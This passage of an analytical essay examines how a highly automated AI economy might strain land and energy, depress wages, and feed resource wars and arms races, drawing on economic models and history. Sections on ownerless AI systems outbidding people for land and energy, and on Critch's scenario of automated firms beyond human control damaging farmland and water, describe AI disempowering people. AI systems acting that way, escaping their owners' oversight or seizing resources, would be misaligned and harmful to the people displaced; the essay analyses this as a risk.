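Mining is only about 1% of American output, so growth would slow very little even if metals became much more expensive. But building up an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining oil.

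Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that only about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, although output has been doubling every six months.

The calculation depends on machines being able to do all or nearly all the jobs in the supply chain. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, since everyone else could move to that task. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people can retrain and move as fast as factories multiply. The tables also leave out land, because they track goods that industries make for one another, so they show how fast an automated economy could copy itself if it never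 ran out of land.

The IEA expects far less, estimating that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It assumes that AI makes existing work more productive, whereas Binder assumes that machines replace the workers. They therefore disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about energy.

### Where would the panels go?

A person's food supplies about 120 watts, so feeding everyone takes about 1 TW. Cropland and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, or nearly 6,000 square metres per person. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and allowing for gaps between the panels. Solar farms on all that land could therefore produce about 60 kilowatts per person, about 500 times the energy in the food. Two-thirds of the land is pasture, much of which is too steep or remote for panels, but cropland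 alone could provide about 20 kilowatts per person.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a current AI server needs about 12 kilowatts and estimates that it could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. That estimate depends on how much computing power a brain needs, which is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. If the central estimate is right, the 60 kilowatts available from the land that feeds one person could run five servers, enough to replace more than 500 workers. A data-centre owner could therefore afford a higher rent for that land than a farmer could.

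The owner would have little reason to pay it while emptier land was available. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, enough for solar panels producing 90 TW, or nearly five times all the energy people use now. Evans and Nam point out that roughly two-thirds of the energy in today's fuels is wasted, so the panels could do more than this comparison suggests. But even if that efficiency allowed another doubling or two, an economy that doubled every two years would fill the Sahara within a decade.

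*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the sunlight on less than 2% of oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use today. This is too optimistic because the calculation uses an output of 500 watts per square metre. The Open University puts the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface at 80,000 TW, an average of about 160 watts per square metre, and ordinary panels turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity. At that rate, 2% of the oceans would supply about 12 times present energy use, and 2% of the deserts, which are much smaller, would supply far less.

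Solar farms in space could supply over a billion times as much energy as people use now. Energy use could then double about 30 more times, provided most of the energy stayed in space and did not heat the Earth.

There is enough energy for both people and machines for a long time if the machines are built in deserts, at sea and later in space. Where developers build them would depend on cost and convenience. Farmland is flat and usually has roads, water and a power grid nearby, so a developer in a hurry might prefer it to a mid-ocean platform.

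### Who gains when land runs short?

Korinek and Stiglitz start with a model that has no land in it:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour, and M is machine labour. Adding H and M means an employer doesn't care which kind of labour it gets. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling all the inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

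If more machine workers arrive while capital (buildings and equipment) stays the same, each worker has less equipment to use and the wage falls. The owners of capital gain whatever existing workers lose. But if capital grows as fast as the machine workforce, the wage returns to its old level. People then earn a shrinking share of a growing total and are no worse off in absolute terms.

Land changes this because its supply is fixed. Suppose 40% of income goes to capital, 40% to labour and 20% to land. The economy starts with 100 units of each, and humans supply all the labour. Capital and the total workforce then double five times, with machines supplying all the new labour.

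| | Before | After five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 3,200 |
| Labour, human and machine | 100 | 3,200 |
| Land | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 1,600 |
| Wage of each worker | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rent of each unit of land | 0.20 | 3.20 |

Output is 16 times higher, but the wage has halved and rent has risen 16-fold. A worker's wage used to rent two units of land and now rents a sixteenth of one. This is Korinek and Stiglitz's result that owners of fixed factors capture the gains while real wages fall. The fall would hurt people most through food and housing, which need land. Even if wages kept up with the price of manufactured goods, workers could have to move farther out of the city to afford somewhere to live.

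In the same table, landowners gain 300 and human workers lose 20, so a government could make up the workers' loss in money terms by taxing away one-fifteenth of the landowners' gain. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that such a tax would not reduce production, because the amount of land stays the same however heavily the government taxes it.

They also note that scarce land would give inventors a reason to find ways to use less of it. In the long run, they argue, growth would depend on how fast such inventions arrived, including taller buildings, better solar panels and food that needs no fields.

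### A race people would lose

Their bleakest scenario drops the assumption that people own the machines. People and AI systems then compete for the same inputs, which each side uses to make more of its own kind. AI systems get better every year at turning energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI systems, while the biology by which people turn food and housing into children hardly changes.

At first, people would benefit. The machines would mostly need materials such as silicon that matter little to people, and would produce plenty of cheap goods in exchange. Later they would bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford enough of either. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population would probably shrink without mass starvation, as couples decided they could not afford the space and schooling they wanted for their children. This seems plausible, since South Korea's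 birth rate is already about a third of the level that would keep its population steady, and the cost of housing and education is among the usual explanations.

Even in theory, machines would not inevitably crowd people out. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) compares how many people and how many machines an economy with a fixed amount of land or energy can support. If the machines are not very productive, each extra one leaves room for fewer people. If they are more productive, adding machines at first lets the economy support more people, because the machines produce more than they use up. An economy of machines alone is also possible. Which of these happens depends on who controls the resources, whether through property rights or by force.

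A company that put all its profits into more data centres would bid as much for land as ownerless machines would, but its shareholders might eventually want to spend the money on something else.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

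Barnett says that in the near term, AI workers might multiply faster than the infrastructure and equipment they use. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Many more workers sharing the same railways and factories would push wages down. However, AI would also speed up construction and invention, and Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives.

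The second route is slower and more certain. Technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, after 30,000 years it would have multiplied by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, fixed supplies of land and energy will limit growth, as they did before the industrial revolution. Wages had a floor then, because workers who earned too little to eat died, and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. Machines that can do any job remove that floor, so the wage can fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

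This argument makes a good case that wages would eventually fall, but it is a poor guide to when. Knowing that growth must reach a limit within 30,000 years is almost no help in predicting the next 20 years, or even the next 100. Barnett's odds for those periods depend on guesses about how soon machines can do every job and whether railways and factories lag behind them.

Barnett is also writing only about wages and does not expect people to starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. The two remaining replies are that people could still earn enough by specialising, and that they would not need to earn anything.

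### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. Total output is highest if the person cooks, so the person still has a job.

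The principle does not determine how well the job pays. The machine cooks five times as many meals in an hour as a person, so nobody will pay a person more than a fifth of what an hour of machine time costs. If machine time costs $100 an hour because machines are scarce and in high demand, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If companies can build as many machines as they like and machine time costs 50 cents an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour.

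Comparative advantage protects wages only while something keeps machines scarce. A shortage of chips or electricity could keep them scarce for years. But if land limits the number of machines, the land shortage that keeps machine time expensive also makes food and housing expensive.

Horses show what can happen to workers whose labour is worth less than their keep. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, and roughly a quarter of its cropland grew feed for them. By 1960 only about 3 million were left. A horse could still pull a cart, but a lorry did the job for less than the cost of the hay, and farmers found other uses for the land. Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and object. They may also prefer one another's company, so some jobs might remain well paid even if a machine could do them; Binder mentions babysitting and singing. How many people could live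 on such work would depend on how much the machines' owners chose to spend on it.

### What would it cost to keep everyone alive?

People who own land or shares would gain from the changes that reduced their wages. About two-thirds of American households own their homes, and many poor farmers own their fields. But the poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of shares. A tenant with no savings would depend on transfers from the start.

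In money terms, those transfers look very affordable. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, which is less than 5% of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. If output grew 32-fold and necessities cost the same as now, the share would fall to about 0.14% of output. Rich countries already give about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. Binder expects full automation to allow much more than survival, and thinks that within a decade or so it could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American.

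The weak point is the assumption that necessities would cost the same. Suppose people's food and homes take up half the land in the earlier example. Renting that land costs 10 out of an output of 100 before the machines arrive, and 160 out of 1,600 afterwards. Rent rises as fast as output, so the cost stays at a tenth of output however rich the economy becomes. Charity that donors hardly noticed would therefore be enough to cover necessities made in factories, but not those that need scarce land.

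People could feed themselves using less land. A common estimate is that farming would need about three-quarters less land if nobody ate animal products. Microbes can also make protein using hydrogen produced with electricity, and a few companies already sell this protein. If such a process wasted nine-tenths of the energy, feeding the world would take 10 TW. The solar panels for that would cover about a million square kilometres, roughly the size of Egypt and a fiftieth of today's farmland. Few people would choose that diet, but it suggests that starvation from lack of land is avoidable.

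No payment would protect people from the kind of disaster behind Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance of human extinction. In the version he described in a 2021 essay, automated companies trade more and more with one another, and no one inside or outside them can slow them down. Eventually they ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The physical figures support part of Critch's forecast. An economy powered by nuclear plants and doubling every two years would add one watt of heat per square metre after about ten years, two watts after twelve, and four after fourteen. Serious oxygen depletion is much less plausible, since burning every known reserve of fossil fuel would use up well under 1% of the oxygen. For the forecast to come true, governments and owners would also have to fail to act for years while the damage was obvious. That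 might happen if AI systems had taken over the decisions, or if each government was afraid to slow down before its rivals did.

### What rivalry adds

Wages fall in Korinek and Stiglitz's model even though it includes no rivalry between powers. Rivalry would put people under more pressure, mainly because a power that spent resources on them would lose ground to its rivals.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two countries that start out the same size. If they reinvested everything, each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, doubling in about ten months. One does so, while the other reinvests half its output and spends the rest on its people. After two years, the first country produces twice as much as the second. The second country would have little to regret if it had no rival, since its people's income would still double about every 20 months. But if the two countries were rivals, its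 government might fear that it would soon be unable to defend itself.

Bare survival costs much less. Suppose the second country spends a fixed amount on its people, equal to 5% of its initial output, and reinvests the rest. As its economy grows, that amount becomes a negligible share of output. Its economy ends up about 5% smaller than its rival's, which at this rate of growth puts it about three weeks behind. A government would have to be extremely frightened, or completely indifferent to its people, to let them die for a three-week lead.

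If rising rents keep the cost at 5% of output, the gap will keep widening. After ten years at the same rate of growth, the rival would be about 50% larger. Growth would slow as land ran short, so the gap would widen more gradually. Still, the worrying combination is a long contest between closely matched powers, with people living on land that has become the limit on growth.

Rivals would also find it harder to agree on limits that protect everyone. Each would get all the output from its own power stations but suffer only part of the warming those stations caused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if even one country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. It adds that authoritarian states might gain on democracies because they can hold down consumption and ignore environmental rules. Binder thinks that some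 country would always be tempted to let the robots in.

A tax on land would withstand this pressure better than most taxes, because landowners cannot move their land, while an AI company can build its next data centre in a country that taxes it less. Rivalry would still create competition for the revenue, because a government that feared its neighbours might spend it on drones.

A country limited to its own territory would run short of land sooner. Covering the whole United States with solar panels would yield about 90 TW, roughly 30 times the energy the country uses now, so a solar-powered American economy would run out of room before its energy use had doubled five times. Farms and pastures occupy about two-fifths of that land. In a peaceful world, American companies could lease desert in North Africa or Australia. A power that did not trust foreign suppliers would have to build at sea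 or in space, turn to nuclear plants and accept the heat they release, take over its own farmland, or seize land from another country.

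## Do states go to war over resources?

Governments have often seized land for its minerals, but over the past century they have usually bought what they needed. Researchers disagree about how many wars resources have caused, partly because they count different things.

### Why scarcity can make an attack worthwhile

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models two countries, one that owns a finite resource, such as oil, and one that buys it. In each period the buyer chooses how much to spend on arms and whether to invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and a better-armed invader captures more.

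Whether the temptation to invade grows over time depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The table compares a resource that buyers can hardly do without (elasticity 0.5) with one they can easily replace (elasticity 2).

| Amount left to sell | Price at elasticity 0.5 | Total value | Price at elasticity 2 | Total value |
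|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| 50 | $4 | $200 | $1.41 | $71 |
| 25 | $16 | $400 | $2 | $50 |

When the elasticity of demand is below 1, the remaining stock becomes more valuable as it shrinks, so each year the buyer has more to gain from invading. Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run estimates for oil of 0.01 to 0.1, and long-run estimates that are higher but still below 1.

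Competition between oil companies increases the risk of war, because no single company considers how its own pumping affects that risk. If companies expect an invasion, they pump faster to sell the oil before they lose it. Oil then becomes scarce sooner, which leads to an earlier invasion.

A government that controls its country's oil can sometimes prevent a war over it by pumping more slowly. But it cannot commit itself to fair prices in future, so the country buying the oil keeps arming to get good terms. The seller in effect pays for those arms through the generous offers it has to make. If those offers would leave it worse off than a war, it stops offering enough to keep the peace.

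The paper's main modern example is the War of the Pacific (1879–84), in which Chile took nitrate deposits in the Atacama Desert from Bolivia and Peru. The three countries had paid little attention to their desert borders until nitrates became valuable as fertiliser. British farmers kept buying nitrates even when prices rose. The conquest paid well, and Chile's national revenue grew from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890. The paper's other case is a series of ancient wars over Lebanese cedar. Because both cases were hand-picked, they can illustrate the paper's theory but not test it.

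AI companies' demand for electricity and rare earths is probably inelastic too, because each is a small part of the cost of computing. But sunlight and land do not run out, and rare earths are scarce mainly because few countries refine them. New refineries would relieve that shortage, unlike a shortage of oil, which new pumps cannot relieve.

### Oil near a border

Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, tested the theory that the location of oil affects whether neighbouring countries go to war. The winner of a border war often gains only a strip of land, so oil near the border is a more tempting target than oil further inland. If both countries have oil near the border, each could lose about as much as it could win, which should make both more cautious.

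The economists measured how far oilfields were from the borders between neighbouring countries and compared those distances with records of military conflict since the Second World War. When one country had oil right at the border and the other had none, the pair was more than three times as likely to come into conflict as a pair without oil. When the oil was far from the border, the risk was hardly higher than with no oil.

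Geology determines where the oil is, so this comparison is more convincing than one between oil-rich and oil-poor countries, which differ in many other ways. It is still imperfect because governments choose where to explore. Also, most of the conflicts in such records are clashes well short of war.

### Why there have been so few oil wars

Meierding, in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), examined a century of conflicts and found no "classic oil war", meaning a major war that a country started simply to get oil. The book's last chapter, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, counts fewer than 20 minor clashes and a few campaigns to capture oil during wars that had begun for other reasons. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait comes closest to an exception.

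Meierding gives four reasons for this restraint. An invasion can wreck the wells and pipelines it is meant to capture, and the local people are likely to resist foreign rule. Other states may retaliate, and investors may refuse to put money into conquered territory. Almost any country can buy oil instead. States avoided wars for oil when it cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145.

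Modern wars over resources other than oil also seem to be rare. Meierding cites Aaron Wolf's finding that states fought no wars and only seven skirmishes over water between 1918 and 1994. But European empires conquered land for gold, spices and iron in earlier centuries, when nationalism was weaker and other states were less likely to object. Modern restraint therefore depends on political conditions that could change.

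This record is compatible with what Caselli and colleagues found, since a border clash over an oilfield counts as a conflict in their data but as a minor incident in Meierding's. Researchers also disagree about motives. Acemoglu and colleagues list the Chaco War of 1932–35, between Bolivia and Paraguay, as a war over land that people wrongly believed to contain oil. Meierding finds that politicians on both sides spread this explanation because it suited them, and that many knew it was false. Lists of past resource wars therefore deserve some suspicion.

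Oil can also lead to war when nobody is trying to seize it. *Fueling the Fire* (Colgan, 2013) links a quarter to a half of wars between states since 1973 to oil through eight mechanisms, only one of which is fighting to own the oil. Oil money can protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home or pay for insurgents abroad, and states may fight over shipping lanes and pipelines.

Colgan's statistics suggest that oil income makes international conflict more likely mainly when a revolutionary government receives it. According to the American research organisation CFR, Colgan found that governments that had not come to power through a revolution started an international conflict about once every ten years, whether or not they had oil. Revolutionary governments without much oil income were 46% more likely to start one, and those with it were 249% more likely. If income from AI had the same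 effect, it could remove restraints on a reckless government but would do little to make a cautious one aggressive.

### Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil. Japan had enough in storage for about two years. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to stop the fleet from interfering while Japanese forces took the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

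Oil explains when and where Japan attacked, but not why it was at war. The United States had imposed the embargo in response to Japan's expansion, and Japan could have sought to end it by withdrawing. Meierding therefore classes the attack on the Indies as an oil campaign within a larger war. The campaign did not solve Japan's oil shortage. Engineers got many of the wells working again, but American submarines sank the tankers, and almost no oil reached Japan in 1945.

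In 1990, Iraq had plenty of oil but not enough money. It owed tens of billions of dollars after its eight-year war with Iran, and it blamed Kuwait for pumping too much oil and driving down the price. It also accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaila field, which crosses their border.

Acemoglu and colleagues say Iraq invaded Kuwait because of the dispute over Rumaila, and the field's location fits the pattern that Caselli and colleagues found. But the invasion doesn't fit the scarcity model well. In the model, a country short of oil attacks because oil has become more valuable, whereas Iraq was a major exporter and oil was cheap. Meierding puts more weight on fear. Saddam Hussein was convinced that the United States meant to overthrow his regime, he had tried other ways to raise money, and Kuwait was weak and rich. The conquest was a disaster for Iraq. The American-led coalition drove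 its army out, and the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

Both governments believed their survival was at stake and that they had run out of other options. A government that thought falling behind in AI would be fatal might reason the same way, especially if a rival had just cut off its chips or metals. Meierding thinks China would be the country most likely to launch an oil campaign in future, but only if it were at war with the United States for global leadership and Washington tried to interrupt its supplies.

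### Does conquest pay?

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can profit from a modern industrial economy. Nazi Germany did so in Western Europe. France's payments to Germany exceeded a third of French output in both 1941 and 1942, and French factories also filled German orders. Liberman argued that people in rich societies have a lot to lose by resisting, and that modern transport and communications help an occupier control them.

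Occupiers did less well when they met determined resistance or damaged the economy they had taken. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to enforce reparations, German workers refused to cooperate, and coal deliveries fell for months until the resistance collapsed. The Soviet Union removed whole factories from East Germany after 1945, but by the late 1970s it was selling oil to its Eastern European allies below the world price.

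Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that globalised production has made rich countries less worth conquering. A company may now make one product across a dozen countries, so a conqueror who takes one gets only part of the process. Foreign firms can take their investment elsewhere, and engineers under occupation are unlikely to invent much. Brooks does not extend this argument to poor countries that rely on raw materials for income, so on this view the places most worth seizing today are weak states with valuable minerals.

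### What AI would change

Soldiers account for most of the cost of holding conquered land. Suppose a region of a million people has mines that would earn an occupier $5 billion a year. The occupier would need 20,000 soldiers, based on a common military rule of thumb of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. American soldiers in Afghanistan cost about $1 million each per year. At that rate, the garrison would cost $20 billion a year, and the occupier would lose $15 billion a year. If machines cut the cost of the garrison by 90%, the occupier would make $3 billion a year.

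Machines would also make the inhabitants less valuable to the occupier. Germany needed French workers to run French factories, but an occupier whose robots did the mining would not have that reason to keep people fed or let them stay.

Colgan points out in the Belfer Center's *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (2013) that states are most likely to fight over resources at sea or in empty territory, where they would not have to govern a hostile population. Cheap robotic garrisons would make such a population easier to control, so states would become more likely to fight over resources on inhabited land too.

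AI would mainly weaken two of Meierding's four obstacles. An occupation would need fewer soldiers, and a power with its own machines and engineers could do without foreign investors. Other states could still retaliate, and an invasion could still wreck the mines. Machines would also help the defenders. A small group with cheap drones might be able to keep a mine shut for years, in which case the garrison would save less than in the example.

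Chips are a much worse target for conquest than minerals. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips in factories that depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. An invader who captured those factories undamaged would soon lack spare parts, and perhaps the engineers to run them. AI models can be stolen by copying them, so no one needs to invade a country to take one.

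But in a contest, a power that cannot capture its rival's resources may do just as well by destroying them. Suppose again that shares are proportional to computing power, and that two powers have 10 units each. If one destroys 5 of the other's units, its share rises from a half to two-thirds, the same gain as from building 10 more units of its own. The temptation is greatest when destroying a data centre costs much less than building one.

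### Greenland and Venezuela

President Trump's demand for Greenland is the clearest recent case of a great power claiming territory with valuable minerals. The island has 25 of the 34 raw materials that the European Commission considers critical, according to Investing News Network's *Trump's Greenland "Framework" Raises Questions Over Critical Minerals and Sovereignty*. Trump refused to rule out taking it by force from Denmark, a NATO ally, and threatened tariffs on allied countries that objected.

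Trump gave different reasons for wanting Greenland. He argued that American control would help with both security and minerals, but at Davos in January 2026 he said he wanted it only "for security" and complained that the minerals lay under 25 feet of ice. The security motive is plausible, because Greenland's position in the Arctic has mattered to American defence since the Second World War.

In September 2026 the three governments signed an agreement that leaves the island Danish. *U.S. Secures 'Permanent Control' of Greenland Security in New Arctic Deal* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the United States gets permanent basing rights and two new defence sites. Countries outside NATO may not set up bases or make sensitive investments there, including in rare earths, unless all three signatories approve. Washington can therefore keep China away from the minerals without owning them.

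The outcome fits Meierding's view that states can usually get what they want more cheaply than by conquest, though the threats may have helped Washington get its terms. The threats also set off Denmark's worst foreign-policy crisis since the Second World War, according to *Trump's Greenland Deal Eases Way for U.S. Business on Arctic Island* in the Hindustan Times. The article adds that harsh Arctic conditions make an immediate rush of mining unlikely.

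AI played a small part at most, since rare earths have many other uses. The most direct link to AI is a hydropowered AI data centre that Drew Horn, a former Trump official, is developing on the island.

Oil was a more open motive in Venezuela. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Trump said that American oil companies would rebuild the country's oil industry. AI was not the reason for the operation, but Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) reports that the American military used AI, especially Anthropic's model Claude, for intelligence analysis and operational support.

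### Attacks on power stations and data centres

The war in Ukraine shows how hard it can be to use a captured power plant. Russia took Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia, in March 2022. From that September, the plant supplied no electricity for at least three years. Russia has also repeatedly bombed Ukraine's other power stations and its grid since October 2022, leaving millions of people without heat or light at times. Those attacks were meant to wear down Ukraine and had nothing to do with competition over AI.

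The first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres came on March 1, 2026, according to Georgia Tech. The United States and Israel had just attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third strike damaged one in Bahrain. Ten days later, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data centre in Tehran.

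An Iranian news agency said Iran had struck the Bahrain data centre because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military does run Claude on Amazon's cloud. But Georgia Tech notes that American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on its bases, so these buildings may have held none. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit hotels and airports. It may have hit the data centres because they were large and had no air defences of their own. AI did not cause the war, though it made the data centres more attractive targets.

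The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that by September, Amazon still could not restore access to its cloud facility in Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the Emirates after the Iranian strikes. Some customers permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that knocking out some of the cooling equipment can take a data centre offline, so an attacker does not need to hit the computers.

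People uninvolved in the fighting also lost services, because the same buildings handled banking, payments and deliveries across the region. The Emirates are now considering spreading out the buildings of a large AI data-centre project and putting some underground. That would make the project harder to destroy but more expensive, and it would not protect the power stations and water plants that both the project and the local population need.

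## What have arms races done to the people of the racing countries?

A government that wants to keep up with a rival needs money, food or land, and its own people are usually the nearest source. Their losses in past races ranged from higher income taxes on the rich in one race to the starvation of millions of peasants in two others.

### Battleships and pensions

Germany's Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to building a battle fleet, which threatened Britain's command of the sea. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made every earlier design obsolete. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this also wiped out Britain's existing advantage, because Germany could now build ships of the same type.

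By early 1909 David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister, faced a deficit of about £16 million, the country's largest ever in peacetime. The main new costs were £8.75 million for old-age pensions and nearly £3 million for warships (Murray, 2009, *The 'People's Budget' A Century On*). The navy wanted eight more Dreadnoughts. According to Hansard (1909), the official record of debates, Lloyd George told Parliament that eight would add nearly fourpence in the pound to income tax, or just under 1.7% of taxable income, while they were under construction. In the same speech, he promised to pay for any ships the country really needed but said it could not afford "to build navies against nightmares".

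Lloyd George's 1909 budget paid for both warships and pensions, mostly by taxing the rich. It raised a little over £10 million from new taxes on income, inheritance, land and the drink trade, and £3.4 million from tobacco and spirits. Most working people earned too little to pay income tax. Of the roughly one million people who did pay it, about three-quarters saw no increase in the tax on their earnings. In a speech that July, reproduced in the Liberal Democrat History Group's *I say their day of reckoning is at hand* (1909), Lloyd George mocked the wealthy Londoners who had demanded a bigger navy but "won't pay" for it.

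Votes had a lot to do with this. According to Hansard, Lloyd George said that every party had promised pensions at election after election "in return for political support, which is all these people had to give". Murray says the governing Liberals had lost two seats to the left in by-elections in July 1907 and feared losing more working-class voters. Only about 60% of British men could vote, and no women could vote in parliamentary elections, but many of the new pensioners were women. People without a vote can therefore benefit from promises politicians make to voters.

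Germany paid for the same race differently, through new taxes that its politicians agreed on in July 1909. The taxes were worth £25 million a year, of which £16 million would come from beer, spirits, tobacco, matches, lighting, wine and coffee, according to the Press Association's *German Finance*. *Some First Effects of Germany's New Taxes* (Parlow, 1909), written for a socialist journal, gives a similar figure, more than 300 million marks, and calls the burden on the poor almost unbearable.

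*The agony of central power* (Hefeker, 2001) explains why German workers paid so much. The national government had no income tax because the states kept income taxes for themselves, and conservatives and the Catholic Centre Party blocked a general inheritance tax. Many states had unequal voting systems that favoured property owners, and conservatives did not want to give control of direct taxes to a national parliament in which every man's vote counted equally. So the government borrowed for the fleet and taxed goods that ordinary people bought.

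Even so, Germany expanded social spending while it built warships. Social spending's share of the national government's budget rose from 17.8% in the early 1890s to 30.6% in 1911–13, while defence's share fell from 65.8% to 53.1%. In 1913, when the government wanted more money for arms, it finally persuaded parliament to tax the wealthy.

Britain's navy stayed ahead of Germany's and later blockaded Germany, but the arms race did not keep the two countries at peace. Hefeker cites the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that Germany's trouble raising money helped cause the First World War, because it convinced German leaders in 1914 that they could not win the arms race and should fight soon.

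### Stalin's ten years

In February 1931, Soviet factory managers promised to raise industrial output by 45% in one year. When some people asked whether the country could slow down, Stalin (1931) replied in *The Tasks of Business Executives* that "those who fall behind get beaten" and listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, British, French and Japanese who had beaten Russia. He said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under.

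The Soviet Union needed foreign machinery and paid for much of it by exporting grain. The state got the grain through *procurement*, in which it set each region a quota and took it, by force if necessary. From late 1929 it also forced peasants to give up their own farms and work on collective ones, where officials could control the harvest more easily. Peasants responded by slaughtering or neglecting their animals, and the number of horses, which pulled the ploughs, fell by 42% between 1929 and 1932. The harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor.

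Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, used formerly secret records to work out how much grain Ukraine had after the 1932 harvest.

| | Grain per person per day |
|---|---|
| Left in the Ukrainian countryside after procurement | 0.50 kg |
| Needed, by official Soviet guidelines | 0.78 kg |
| If the harvest had fed everyone in Ukraine, including the towns | 0.79 kg |
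| If the state had taken nothing from the Ukrainian countryside | 1.01 kg |
| In the other republics, if they had lived on their own harvest | 1.00 kg |

Ukraine therefore grew enough to feed itself, and the rest of the country could have managed without Ukrainian grain. The calculation does not include losses in storage and transport, which were perhaps 5%, but the guidelines were generous and people also ate other foods.

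Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million of the dead were in Ukraine, and 1 to 1.5 million were in Kazakhstan. In January 1933, near the worst of the famine, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop hungry peasants from leaving.

Rivalry with Japan partly explains the Soviet famine of 1932-33. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, report that the government tried especially hard to build up grain reserves from the autumn of 1931, when Japan invaded Manchuria and threatened the Soviet Far East. The government still exported 1.8 million tons of grain from the 1932 harvest, enough to feed more than 6 million people for a year at the official ration.

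But both demands shrank as the famine grew. Exports had been 4.8 million tons the year before, and the reserves never reached the planned level. Davies and Wheatcroft take this as evidence that the shortage was real and that Stalin did not set out to starve the peasants. They find no order to do so in the most secret papers, and they count 35 decisions in 1933 to send small amounts of food to the countryside. They still hold Stalin responsible, because he cared more about industry than peasants' lives. Foreign aid had saved many people in the famine of 1921–22, but he did not ask for it this time, partly because asking would have exposed the failure of his policies.

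Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus and found that the share of Ukrainians in a province's population predicted its death rate in the 1933 famine, but the amount of grain it grew did not. When two provinces had similar harvests, the state took a larger share of the grain from the one with more Ukrainians, and more people died there. The pattern also appears among districts within a province and in areas outside Ukraine. It does not appear in the famine of 1892, so Ukrainian farming and village life are unlikely to explain it.

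They estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others. That figure is less certain than the finding that Ukrainians died at a higher rate. No records give deaths by ethnic group, so they had to infer them from where people lived. They also start from about 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, which is well below the usual estimates, probably because many deaths went unrecorded.

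The two accounts may be compatible. Stalin may not have planned a famine but may still have chosen, once grain ran short, to take it from the people he trusted least. Ukrainians had resisted collective farming more strongly than others, and in August 1932 he wrote that "we may lose Ukraine". If the need to catch up with foreign powers had been the only cause, the state would have had no reason to take more grain from Ukrainians than from Russians with the same harvest.

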